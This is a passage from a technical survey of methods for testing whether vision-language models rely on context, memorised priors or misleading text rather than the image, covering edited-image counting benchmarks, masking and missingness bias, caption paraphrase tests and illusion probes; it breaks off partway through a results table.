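
$$E(d)=\tfrac12 e_{O}+\tfrac12 e_{N}+d\,(e_{C}-e_{N})$$

Here *e*_C is the model's error on misleading questions, *e*_N its error on harmless questions with the same correct answer, and *e*_O its error on questions with the opposite answer. The term in brackets is the model's reliance, measured on the benchmark's own questions.

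CueDial shows that a model's confidence is a poor warning sign. When pasted text denied the presence of a visible object, the models it misled still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures. Selecting the most confident model could lead to an error more than 40 points above that of the best candidate, while selecting by SRA kept the gap within 3 points. SRA had no such advantage on SCAM's stickers. Selecting by SRA and selecting by ordinary error led to the same model, which was not the best one, because errors on COCO questions did not predict errors on SCAM's clean photographs.

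### Familiar objects with an unusual number of parts

Counting tests apply the same idea to memorised facts. The cue is a familiar subject, such as a bird, and the edit gives it an unusual number of legs. Vo and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 17.05% across seven topics on VLMBias. The models were right on 1% of the pictures of three-legged birds and 2.5% of the pictures of five-legged mammals. They scored 0.4% on altered car logos and 18% on altered shoe logos. They scored at about chance on modified optical illusions, which are also part of the set.

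For the seventh topic, Vo and colleagues invented grids of circles or tally marks. The number of marks in each cell follows a simple pattern, except in one cell, and the question is about that cell. The models often gave the number that the surrounding cells implied. The models could not have memorised these grids, so a misleading expectation can also come from the rest of the picture.

Later models have the same difficulty. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and edited images in five domains and separates errors that match the usual answer from other errors. GPT-5's results were:

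| Domain | Correct on originals | Correct on edited images | Usual answer on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Existence of an object | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

The contrast is clearest in counting. In medicine, GPT-5 got about four in ten of the original images wrong, so some of its errors on the edited images may come from difficulty with the images rather than from the edits. In industry, it did better on the edited images than on the originals. Model size made little difference to counting. Qwen3-VL scored 14.8% with 8 billion parameters and 13.0% with 32 billion.

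*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from the summer of 2026. Its dataset has 554 pairs of generated pictures. In each pair, one picture shows the usual number of some part and the other shows an unusual number, such as six wheels on a car or five heads on a giraffe. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 91.6% for the usual pictures and 49.5% for the altered ones. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on the usual pictures (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, below two smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

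The rise from 17% on VLMBias to about 50% on CounterCount does not show that models improved, because the two studies have no models in common and use different kinds of pictures. VLMBias usually adds or removes a single element and includes chessboards with about 30 pieces, while CounterCount keeps most counts small and often makes larger changes. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference in scores, since the CounterCount models still averaged 46.8% on open-ended questions.

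Researchers have also built such conflicts outside counting. Alzahrani and colleagues compare their own benchmark with others, including ViLP, a 2025 set of 900 images with open-ended questions that test for language priors.

### A strong prior or poor perception

A model asked to count the legs of a three-legged bird may answer "two" because it relies on a learned association between birds and two legs, or because it fails to detect the third leg. High accuracy on ordinary birds does not show which explanation is correct, since the association alone gives the right answer for those birds.

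The pattern of wrong answers is more informative. On CounterCount's altered pictures, the models gave the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, that share would have been about a third. In the open-ended version, which offers no options, it was still about 74%.

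This evidence is ambiguous when an edit adds a leg, because a model could give the usual count either by relying on what it expects or by overlooking one leg. Removing a part is a better test, because overlooking parts would then push the answer further below the usual count. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of those with parts added. Overlooked parts cannot explain the result for removed parts, so it is good evidence that the models fill in what they expect. The researchers interpret it the same way, and suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook than added ones.

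Poor counting still contributes to errors on the altered pictures, where accuracy fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy showed no such decline on the unaltered pictures, presumably because models can recall that a spider has eight legs without counting them.

The most direct control would show the same number of similar parts on an object with no usual count. If the model counts those correctly but fails on the bird, the error comes from its prior. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) comes close to this comparison. Two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on VLMBias's altered animals but almost 100% on the animals in a related counting set labelled "unbiased". This contrast is evidence against poor perception as the cause only if the usual number of legs is wrong or unknown for the animals in the second set. Otherwise, the models could answer correctly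 from recall.

The same study trained both models further on simple computer-drawn animals with varying numbers of legs. The models' accuracy on the VLMBias animals rose to between 22% and 35%, with smaller and less consistent gains on other subjects. The training may have weakened the models' prior about how many legs an animal has, or it may have taught them to see legs better. The result is consistent with either explanation.

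Alzahrani and colleagues also tried to weaken the prior directly by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, so that the subject was harder to recognise. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 4.8 points. But the blurring also highlights those parts, so some of the gain may come from easier perception. Outlining them without blurring the rest would separate the two effects.

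Replacing the name of the subject with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", changed almost nothing, so the picture alone is enough to evoke the usual count. Warning the models that some images were altered raised average accuracy only to 53.8%, and letting four of them reason at length before answering added 3.8 points. These small gains are consistent with a prior that is hard to override, but also with poor perception of the altered part.

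Similar doubts apply to the tests with erased objects and pasted text. A model that reports an erased microwave may be relying on the kitchen, or it may have mistaken a toaster oven for one. A better control for such mistakes would ask about an absent object that resembles something in the picture but does not belong in the scene. Asking about an elephant does not rule them out, because nothing in the kitchen looks like an elephant. Poor perception can also make reliance on a cue look low. LLaVA-1.5 could not read the labels that Mohammad and Younis pasted in, so its resistance to them does not show that it relies on the object rather than the text.

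### Artefacts of the edit

Every edit changes more than the intended cue. Inpainting avoids the hole that a black rectangle leaves, but it can smear the background or miss a shadow. Asking both questions about the same edited picture, as in the microwave example, cancels the effect of general damage such as a smeared background, because the damage is present both times. Traces of the erased object still affect the result, since a microwave's shadow makes "yes" more likely only for the microwave question, which inflates the reliance score.

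To look for traces of the erased objects, Mohammad and Younis ran an object detector on their 100 edited pictures. At a low confidence threshold, it still found the erased object in 20 of them. Dropping those pictures lowered average reliance on scene context from 0.274 to 0.228, hardly changed the ranking of the models, and raised the correlation with hallucination on COCO from 0.78 to 0.89. The traces therefore inflated the scores but did not produce the differences between models.

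In tests on two small models, they also made placebo edits, using the same tool to inpaint patches of background as large as the object while leaving all labelled objects alone. These edits should not affect the answer. They changed the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") by 0.32–0.41, whereas erasing the object changed it by 2.8–3.8. Inpainting itself thus had roughly a tenth of the effect of removing the object.

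The counting studies have no placebo of this kind. They compare an edited picture with its original, so the drop in accuracy includes any effect of the editing itself. An edit that changed the colour or texture of one leg but kept the number of legs would measure that effect.

Another check is to repeat the experiment with a different editing tool. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed one object at a time from 307 scenes and measured how much the descriptions by people and by 19 VLMs changed. The models were more sensitive than people to the size of the removed object. The researchers first edited the pictures with Google's Nano Banana 2, then remade all 1,306 edited versions with MAT, an older inpainting model of a different design. The difference between models and people remained, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one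 editor. However, both editors used the same object outlines, so any mistakes in the outlines could affect both sets of images.

Generative editors can also change the picture outside the outline. In one of these scenes, removing a television also removed the pink glow of its lights from the wall. Wen and colleagues measured the changes outside each outline and found that they were only weakly related to the object's size. The changes affected descriptions by models and people to a similar degree, so they do not explain why the models were more sensitive to size.

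None of these checks shows that the answer marked correct for the edited image is right, so a person usually has to verify it. Vo and colleagues reviewed all their generated pictures and rejected those with debatable answers. Wen and colleagues had two people judge whether each object was gone, then reviewed every case in which either said no.

Wrong labels can greatly inflate a model's measured error, even on unedited pictures. Mohammad and Younis used Claude Opus 5.5 to review questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label, and a person checked a sample of its decisions. Removing the questions it flagged cut the error of the model SRA chose on an earlier OpenImages test from 18.4% to 9.1%, so about half of that model's apparent errors were probably labelling mistakes. The model chosen by ordinary error also improved, from 31.2% to 21.4%, but the model SRA chose still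 had the lower error.

Alzahrani and colleagues went further and gave people the same multiple-choice questions as the models. People scored 98.9% on the usual pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, which is strong evidence that the labels are right and the changes visible. The scores are a less fair measure of how much better people are than models, because each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which removes most individual slips. The participants also had good reason to expect altered pictures, since six of the ten practice questions they answered to qualify were about such pictures.

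## Masking part of the image

Occlusion testing, unlike the edits in the previous section, does not require the tester to suspect a particular cue in advance. The tester hides one region of the picture, runs the model again and takes the change in its output as the region's importance. Repeating this across the picture produces a map of importance.

### What occlusion measures

For a region *r* of image *x*, the importance is

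$$I(r)=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus r})$$

Here *s* is the model's score for an answer, such as its probability, and *x*∖*r* is the image with the region hidden. If the probability of "tennis" falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when a patch covers the racket, the racket's importance is 0.30.

Scores are more informative than answers because masking can change a score without changing the answer. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, hid the object that a yes/no question was about and recorded the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". In many cases, the difference shrank even though the answer stayed "yes".

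Masking assumes that the hidden region no longer carries any information and that hiding it does not disturb how the model processes the rest of the image. Both conditions are hard to meet. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a mask removes content but also adds a new colour and a new shape. The tester wants to measure only the effect of removing the content.

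Even a perfect mask can fail to reveal the effect of a cue that has a substitute. If the racket and the net are each enough for the model to answer "tennis", hiding only one changes little, and both appear unimportant. The tester has to hide them together to see their effect.

### Masks that look like something else

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed how badly the assumption can fail. They studied image classifiers that choose one of 1,000 categories for a photograph, including ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. When they blacked out half of each photograph in small random squares, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares resembles a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this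 kind of distortion missingness bias.

Covering a quarter of the picture was enough to make most of ResNet-50's predictions unrelated to what the picture showed. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first, so an occlusion test would have rated parts of the background as important.

Using the same network, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that accuracy, averaged over all amounts of masking, was 18% when they blacked out squares at random and 34% when they started with the most relevant ones. This is probably because relevant squares lie next to each other and form a solid patch, while random squares form a maze-like pattern, and not because random parts of the picture matter more.

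The bias also affects explanations built on masking. LIME, a popular attribution method, hides many random combinations of image regions and uses the model's outputs to estimate how much each region contributes. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different mask colours. The regions it ranked highest overlapped across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

They then masked the top-ranked regions to see how fast the predictions changed. LIME's explanations for ResNet-50 did no better than random ones. This result is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems, because the test also uses black masks. If masking any region changes the prediction, the test cannot distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. The disagreement between explanations produced with different mask colours is more direct evidence that the explanations were unreliable.

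Training the network on masked pictures made its predictions much more stable under masking, and the test could then distinguish its LIME explanations from random ones. However, the retrained network is a different model and may not behave like the one being studied.

### Measuring the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same bias in a vision transformer, the type of image encoder most VLMs use. Their model detected a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.

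They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and unmasked images:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here *p*_c is the share of unmasked images that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q*_c is the share of masked ones. If a model calls half of the unmasked scans healthy and 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19, using natural logarithms. The bias is zero if masking doesn't change the shares.

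A mask that covers the tumour should make "healthy" more likely, so a shift in the shares is not always an error. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also used masks that avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, and the shift remained. Similarly, when a VLM is asked whether an object is present, random masks will hide some of the objects, so some increase in "no" answers is appropriate.

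### Dropping tokens instead of painting pixels

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the tester must fill the masked region with something. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token that also encodes its position, and its attention layers accept any number of tokens. The tester can therefore delete the masked region's tokens before these layers and leave the others with their original positions. This avoids adding a black square, which could lead the network to classify the image as a crossword.

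In Jain and colleagues' tests, a small vision transformer with dropped tokens usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction changed, the new category was usually related to the old one. The same transformer with blacked-out patches did worse, but still much better than ResNet-50, so part of the improvement came from the type of network. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and describes token dropping as free of missingness bias.

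The evidence from VLMs is less reassuring. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) dropped an object's tokens before the image encoder in three VLMs from 2024. One demonstration masked a monkey in a tree and asked Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with the picture. The model described the silhouette of an animal floating in the air when the monkey was blacked out, but described branches and leaves and reported nothing wrong when the monkey's tokens were dropped. Adding random noise to the dropped area made no difference, which confirms that the model did not receive those pixels.

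But the models still often reported the missing objects. On COCO photographs with strong contextual cues, Qwen2-VL did so 35% of the time after token dropping, compared with 14% for ordinary photographs with similar cues but without the object. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the dropped tokens made the input unfamiliar. Alternatively, the edited photographs may have had more of the object's usual surroundings, since the object had really been there. Dropping the same number of tokens from ordinary photographs without the object would help separate these explanations.

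Lan and colleagues tested newer VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, but removed tokens after the image encoder. Removing a random 75% of them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5 on POPE by only about 3%. The encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens could still describe the missing areas. The small drop therefore does not show that three-quarters of each picture was unimportant.

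Neither experiment shows how much missingness bias current VLMs have. To find out, researchers would need to drop irrelevant tokens before the encoder and check whether the answers stay the same.

### What the visible part reveals

A mask can also fail because the rest of the picture reveals what is behind it. Lan and colleagues tested seven open VLMs on POPE questions about objects that were present. They first blacked out only the object's pixels, which left its silhouette, and then the whole rectangle around it. On average, the models answered "yes" for 96% of the original pictures, 82% of those with a silhouette and 62% of those with a rectangle.

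A "yes" in these conditions is not necessarily a mistake, because a black patch shaped like a baseball glove probably covers a glove. The rectangle removes this clue but also hides more of the surroundings, so the drop from 82% to 62% does not show how much the silhouette contributed.

To test whether a network was recognising objects from the shape of the mask, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut the mask into four pieces and moved each to the opposite corner of the picture. This kept the mask's colour and total area but destroyed its shape. It also uncovered parts of the object, so accuracy should rise somewhat even if shape has no effect. They therefore compared the rise across masking methods. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black or grey masks than with a method that keeps the masked area out of the network's computation. This suggests that ResNet-50 was recognising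 these objects partly from the shape of the mask. A tester who overlooked this would overestimate how much the network relied on the background.

### Asking a model which part it can see

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look*, encountered a related problem when they tested whether a VLM can tell which part of a picture it has received. They chose a rectangular window in each picture, hid everything outside it and asked Qwen3-VL-8B for the coordinates of the visible region. They scored its answers by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

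| What the model received | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| The full picture, so the correct box is the whole frame | 0.52 |
| The picture with everything outside the window painted black | 0.75 |
| The same, painted grey | 0.77 |
| The picture with the vectors for hidden patches set to zero | 0.58 |
| The same, with those vectors set to their mean | 0.76 |
| Only the window, as if it were a complete picture | 0.18 |
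| Only the window, with each patch keeping its original position | 0.18 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the scores of 0.75 and above to a shortcut. The model often drew a box around the most prominent object instead of the visible region. If a person fills three-quarters of the window, a box around that person has an IoU of 0.75, whether or not the model can detect where the window ends.

The full picture gives a clue that this happens. Any box inside the frame has an IoU equal to the share of the frame it covers, so a score of 0.52 means the model's boxes covered only about half of a fully visible picture. Another possible explanation for the painted pictures is that the model finds the sharp border the paint leaves around the window, as it would any other rectangle.

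Encoding only the window removes both the border and the hidden content. The original positions still give the model enough information to locate the window, but the untrained model scored 0.18 with or without them. After training on such examples, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.37 for a version trained without the original positions. The low initial score may therefore reflect an unfamiliar task and input as well as a lack of awareness. The study covers mainly one family of models because many other VLMs do not encode absolute positions as the test requires.

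The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the answers depended on the window. They compared each predicted box with the window from a different picture and recalculated the average IoU, which should fall if the predictions depend on the window. For the model before this training, the average rose slightly, so its boxes had no useful connection to the windows it received.

The permutation test detects answers that ignore the input, but it would not detect the object shortcut. A box around a visible person usually overlaps the correct window more than it overlaps a window from another picture, so a model using this shortcut would pass the test.

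### Comparing the kinds of mask

Each way of hiding a region leaves some information behind or adds something new.

| Mask | What may remain | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The object's outline | Sharp edges and a colour typical of dark objects |
| Grey or the average colour | The object's outline | Edges and a colour typical of grey objects |
| Noise mixed into the picture | Much of the content | An unnatural texture |
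| Blur | Large shapes and colours | A loss of detail in one area |
| Inpainting | The hidden part, if the tool recreates it | Content that the tester did not choose |
| Dropped tokens | Traces of the content, if dropped after the encoder | A gap in the positions, often larger than the object |

In Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests with random squares, average accuracy was 24% with grey masks and 18% with black ones. Black masks also caused errors such as mistaking a prairie grouse for a black grouse. These errors make the visible part of the picture seem less useful than it is. Jain and colleagues found that the average colour and random colours had much the same effect as black. The advantage of grey can also depend on training, since a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches handled them far better.

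Blurring reduced the bias in Jain and colleagues' tests but did not remove it, and people could still roughly identify pictures that were entirely blurred. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) prefers blurred images to black ones or noise for VLMs because blurring disturbs the input least. The two findings are compatible, since a mask that changes the picture less usually also hides less. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that pictures also often remain recognisable under heavy pixel noise, and that masking whole patches removes their content more effectively.

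The choice of mask can determine whether a model expresses uncertainty. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option. When black covered 75% of the picture, none of the seven models chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time. When the researchers instead mixed the whole picture with 75% noise, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80% of the time, while most of the others still rarely did.

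Inpainting can recreate what the tester meant to hide, for example by drawing a new snout on a dog. Dropping tokens avoids this, but it requires access to the model's code and cannot follow an outline exactly. Hosseini and colleagues could not drop an area smaller than 28 by 28 pixels in Qwen2-VL, so they also removed a margin around each object.

### Checking a result with several masks

Because no mask is neutral, a tester should use several and compare each with a matched control. The control hides an irrelevant region of the same size with the same kind of mask. For mask type *m*, the corrected importance of region *r* is

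$$I_m(r)=s(x_{\setminus r'}^{m})-s(x_{\setminus r}^{m})$$

where *r*′ is the irrelevant region. Suppose the probability of "tennis" is 0.90 for the original picture, and hiding the racket or an equally large patch of empty court gives these results:

| Mask | Racket hidden | Empty court hidden | Corrected importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Blur | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Dropped tokens | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

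Without the control, the racket's importance would range from 0.22 to 0.40, depending on the mask. The corrected values are close together, which is good evidence that the racket itself matters. If only the black mask gave a large value, the tester should suspect that the mask caused it.

The masks should have different weaknesses. Matching results from black and grey masks are weak evidence, because both masks preserve the object's outline. If the outline could reveal the answer, the tester should also cover the object with a plain rectangle and cover a control region with a rectangle of the same size. Several control regions are better than one, since a patch that looks irrelevant may contain a cue the tester has not noticed.

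Hosseini and colleagues carried out part of this check. They hid objects in photographs from HardImageNet, a set of pictures with strong contextual cues, using both black pixels and dropped tokens. They compared how often the models reported the hidden object in pictures with the strongest and weakest cues. The difference was 17 percentage points with black pixels and 13 with dropped tokens for Qwen2-VL, 17 and 11 for Llama-3.2, and 9 and 11 for LLaVA-1.6. Finding a difference with both masks supports the conclusion that context affects the answers, although the size of the effect varied with the mask. The comparison did not include equally large masks on irrelevant regions, so it cannot show how many false reports the masking itself caused.

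## Rewording the question and adding misleading text

Researchers can also keep the image fixed and change the text. A paraphrase should leave the model's answer unchanged, but an edit that alters the meaning, such as replacing "same" with "different", should change the model's answer whenever the correct answer changes.

Invariance means that a model's answer stays the same when the text is paraphrased, and sensitivity means that the answer responds when the meaning changes. A model can pass a test of either one without understanding the text.

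| How the model treats the text | After a paraphrase | After a change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Same answer (correct) | Same answer (wrong) |
| Reacts to any edit | New answer (wrong) | New answer (correct) |
| Follows its meaning | Same answer (correct) | New answer (correct) |

A model that ignores the text gets a perfect score on paraphrases, so researchers need both tests.

### Paraphrased and flipped captions

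Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, ran both tests on nine dual encoders, using 40,000 COCO photographs with five human captions each. A program made up to six paraphrases and six "flips" of each caption. Simple paraphrases add a frame such as "a photo of", while advanced ones use synonyms, the passive voice or reordered clauses. A flip replaces one word for an object, colour or number with another of the same kind, such as "dog" with "cat".

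Let *s*(*I*, *c*) be the model's similarity score for image *I* and its original caption *c*, and let *c*′ be a paraphrase and *c*† a flip. Lee's first two measures are

$$\text{invariance error}=\text{mean}\,|s(I,c)-s(I,c')|,\qquad \text{sensitivity gap}=\text{mean}\,[s(I,c)-s(I,c^{\dagger})]$$

The third, the positive rate, is the share of flips that score lower than the original caption. A model that ordered the captions at random would have a positive rate of 0.5.

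| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 |

A flip lowered EVA02-CLIP's score about six times as much as a paraphrase changed it. Harmless rewording strongly affected SigLIP base's scores, and the model scored the false caption above the true one slightly more than half the time.

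CLIP ViT-B/16 had a positive rate of 0.955 for objects but only 0.665 for numbers, a weakness that the averages don't show. Its sensitivity gap for numbers was 0.004, half its average response to a paraphrase (the invariance error). This comparison is rough, because positive and negative gaps cancel in the average while the invariance error counts every change as positive. But Lee also flipped captions that the program had already paraphrased, and the model's overall positive rate fell to 0.747, so the effect of the wording can hide the effect of a false statement.

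Lee links SigLIP's poor results to its training, which scores each image-caption pair separately, whereas CLIP's compares each image with a whole batch of captions. The study did not vary this factor alone, and a larger SigLIP model had an invariance error of only 0.013, so the training method is at most part of the explanation. SigLIP base also had a positive rate of 0.466 for objects, which is surprising for a model that can classify photographs by matching them to category names. Researchers should check that the captions were in the format used in SigLIP's training before concluding that the model ignores nouns in captions.

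### Four new questions about the same image

Singla and colleagues changed the questions more freely. They took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. One was a rewrite of the original question, two combined sub-questions about details of the image, and the fourth was based on the image alone.

All eleven models tested did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9% on these, Qwen3.5-9B's from 69.3% to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal's from 49.8% to 10.0%. The researchers argue that, because the images are the same, these differences must reflect how far each phrasing lets a model answer from memorised text patterns.

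Their own blind test is evidence against this. Without the images, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 8.7% of the original questions and 3.9% of those written from the image alone. That is a drop of about 5 points, compared with 27 points when the model also had the images. The wording could still help a model that has the image, but the text alone was rarely enough to answer the original questions.

Difficulty is a simpler explanation. Gemini was prompted to write "extremely challenging" questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the difficulty of those written from the image alone at 4.07 out of 5 on average, compared with about 2.5 for the originals. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to these image-only questions. The new questions also cover different things, whereas a paraphrase test has to keep the correct answer the same, so a change in accuracy is not a failure of invariance.

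The blind test is more useful on its own. Without the images, the six open models tested answered only 1–9% of the questions in any set correctly, so these questions are hard to guess. The researchers did not run the test on the other five models, which include all the commercial ones.

They also trained Qwen3.5-4B further on each set, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, well-formatted answers. Its accuracy on the questions written from the image alone rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. They describe this as reduced reliance on text, but higher accuracy could also come from better reasoning or, as they acknowledge, better formatting. They would need to measure reliance on text before and after training to show that it fell.

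### Illusions with the answer reversed

VI-Probe varies the image and the question together. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built it from 27 classic visual illusions (11 of size, 7 of colour and 9 of orientation). In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. A model that calls the lines equal may have compared them, or may have recognised a famous illusion and recalled the answer.

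To tell these explanations apart, the researchers made versions in which the lines really are unequal, with ten levels of alteration. They also made controls without the arrowheads.

| | With arrowheads | Without arrowheads |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lines | Original illusion | Original control |
| Unequal lines | Altered illusion | Altered control |

Fifteen models answered two opposite questions about each picture, such as "Are the two black lines of equal length?" and whether they are different in length. If the lines are equal, there are four possible pairs of answers:

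| "Equal?" | "Different?" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistent and correct |
| No | Yes | Consistent but wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Inconsistent |
| No | No | Inconsistent |

Three measures summarise these results:

- Polarity-flip consistency is the share of pairs in which the two answers are opposite, whether or not they are correct.
- Polarity-flip accuracy is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct.
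- The template fixation index is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice. It equals one minus the consistency.

GPT-5 had a consistency of 92.3% and an accuracy of 61.2%, so 31.1% of its pairs were consistent but wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer twice in 46.8% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each question.

Consistency measures sensitivity to the question but not to the image. A model that did not use the image and always treated the lines as equal would answer "yes" and then "no" every time, and so score 100% on consistency.

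### The illusion multiplier

Sun and colleagues wanted to know how much of the drop in accuracy on altered pictures was specific to illusions. They divided the drop on illusions by the drop on controls, counting a picture as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly:

$$R=\frac{|A_{O}-A_{P}|}{|A_{OC}-A_{PC}|+0.001}$$

Here *A*_O and *A*_P are the accuracies on original and altered illusions, and *A*_OC and *A*_PC are those on the matching controls. The small constant prevents division by zero. For GPT-5,

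$$R=\frac{91.72-4.45}{96.55-52.24}=\frac{87.27}{44.31}=1.97$$

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

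Sun and colleagues interpret a multiplier above 1 as "memory override", meaning that the model answers from its memory of the illusion instead of from the image. They interpret a value near 1 as competition between memory and perception, and a lower value as a sign of weak visual processing.

The ratio is hard to interpret for models with low accuracy on the original illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 22.4% on them, so its accuracy could not drop by more than 22.4 points. Its accuracy on controls dropped by 63.8 points, so its multiplier could not have exceeded 0.35 even if it had answered every question from memory. The ratio also treats a rise in accuracy the same as a drop. In a separate test on size illusions, GPT-4o-mini had a multiplier of 1.15 because its accuracy rose from 19.8% on the originals to 66.9% on the altered versions.

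### Recall or a favoured answer

Even for GPT-5, the multiplier is not enough to establish memory override. GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 44 points on the controls, which contain no illusion to remember, so about half of the 87-point drop may have another cause. It may miss many small differences and treat the lines as equal.

Subtracting the control's error rate, as in the cue-conflict tests above, shows the effect more clearly. The features that create the illusion raised GPT-5's error rate by 48 points on altered pictures but only 5 points on originals, so they pushed it towards the familiar answer. For Claude Opus 4.1, the increases were 22 and 21 points. The features therefore made both kinds of picture harder without clearly favouring either answer, which the multiplier of 1.01 does not show.

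A model that always gave the answer for the original illusion would average 50% across original and altered illusions, as would one that guessed at random for each picture but answered both questions consistently. No model averaged above 48.4%. Inconsistent answers count as errors and lower these averages, but the scores still give little evidence that the models could tell altered illusions from original ones.

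Sun and colleagues conclude that Claude Haiku 4.5 relies on the current picture more than on memory, because it scored slightly higher on altered illusions (50.7%) than on originals (45.5%). But both scores are close to those of the coin-tossing model. Its better results on the controls show that it can compare simple shapes, but not that it did so successfully when the illusion was present.

A change to the instructions gives better evidence that GPT-5 recalls the usual answer. The researchers told the models to set aside world knowledge and judge only what they could see. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on altered pictures and fell from 98% to 14% on originals. On the controls, its accuracy stayed at 100% on originals and rose only from 60% to 65% on altered pictures. The instruction had a large effect only on pictures containing an illusion, as expected if GPT-5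 normally recalls the answer.

The researchers also conclude that GPT-5 has enough visual ability to solve the altered illusions once it stops relying on memory. Their results do not support this, because its average score across original and altered illusions fell from 50% to 40%. The instruction mostly switched GPT-5 from favouring one answer to favouring the other. GPT-5 may have answered as if the questions were tricks, or the original illusions may have misled it as they mislead people.

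The illusion's features may also make small differences harder to see. Researchers could test this by adding unfamiliar shapes that make the comparison equally difficult but belong to no known illusion. If GPT-5 did much better with those shapes, recall would be the more likely explanation.

Varying the strength of the alteration does not resolve the question. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength, which Sun and colleagues interpret as complete memory override. But its accuracy on the altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the strength increased. A larger difference between two lines should be easier to see, so the strength scale does not seem to measure how visible the difference is to the model.

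### False text with its own answer option

The questions so far contain no false information. A researcher can also add a false statement to the prompt and check whether the model repeats it. However, if the statement agrees with the model's language prior, the researcher cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the added text or from the prior.

In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used separate answer options to match the image, the added text and prior knowledge. For example, the options for a question about how many propellers a drone has are eight, as shown in the image; six, as stated in the text; and four, the number most drones have.

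The benchmark has 300 samples, based on pictures from ViLP. On each sample, a model must first choose the ordinary answer in two checks, one with an ordinary picture and matching text, and one with a question but no picture or hint. It then takes two tests in which the picture and the text conflict, with their answers swapped between the two tests. In the second test, for example, the picture might show six propellers while the text says eight.

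The eleven open models passed both checks on 94–98% of the samples. Five of them gave these results on the conflict tests:

| Model | Matches the image | Matches the false text | Matches the prior |
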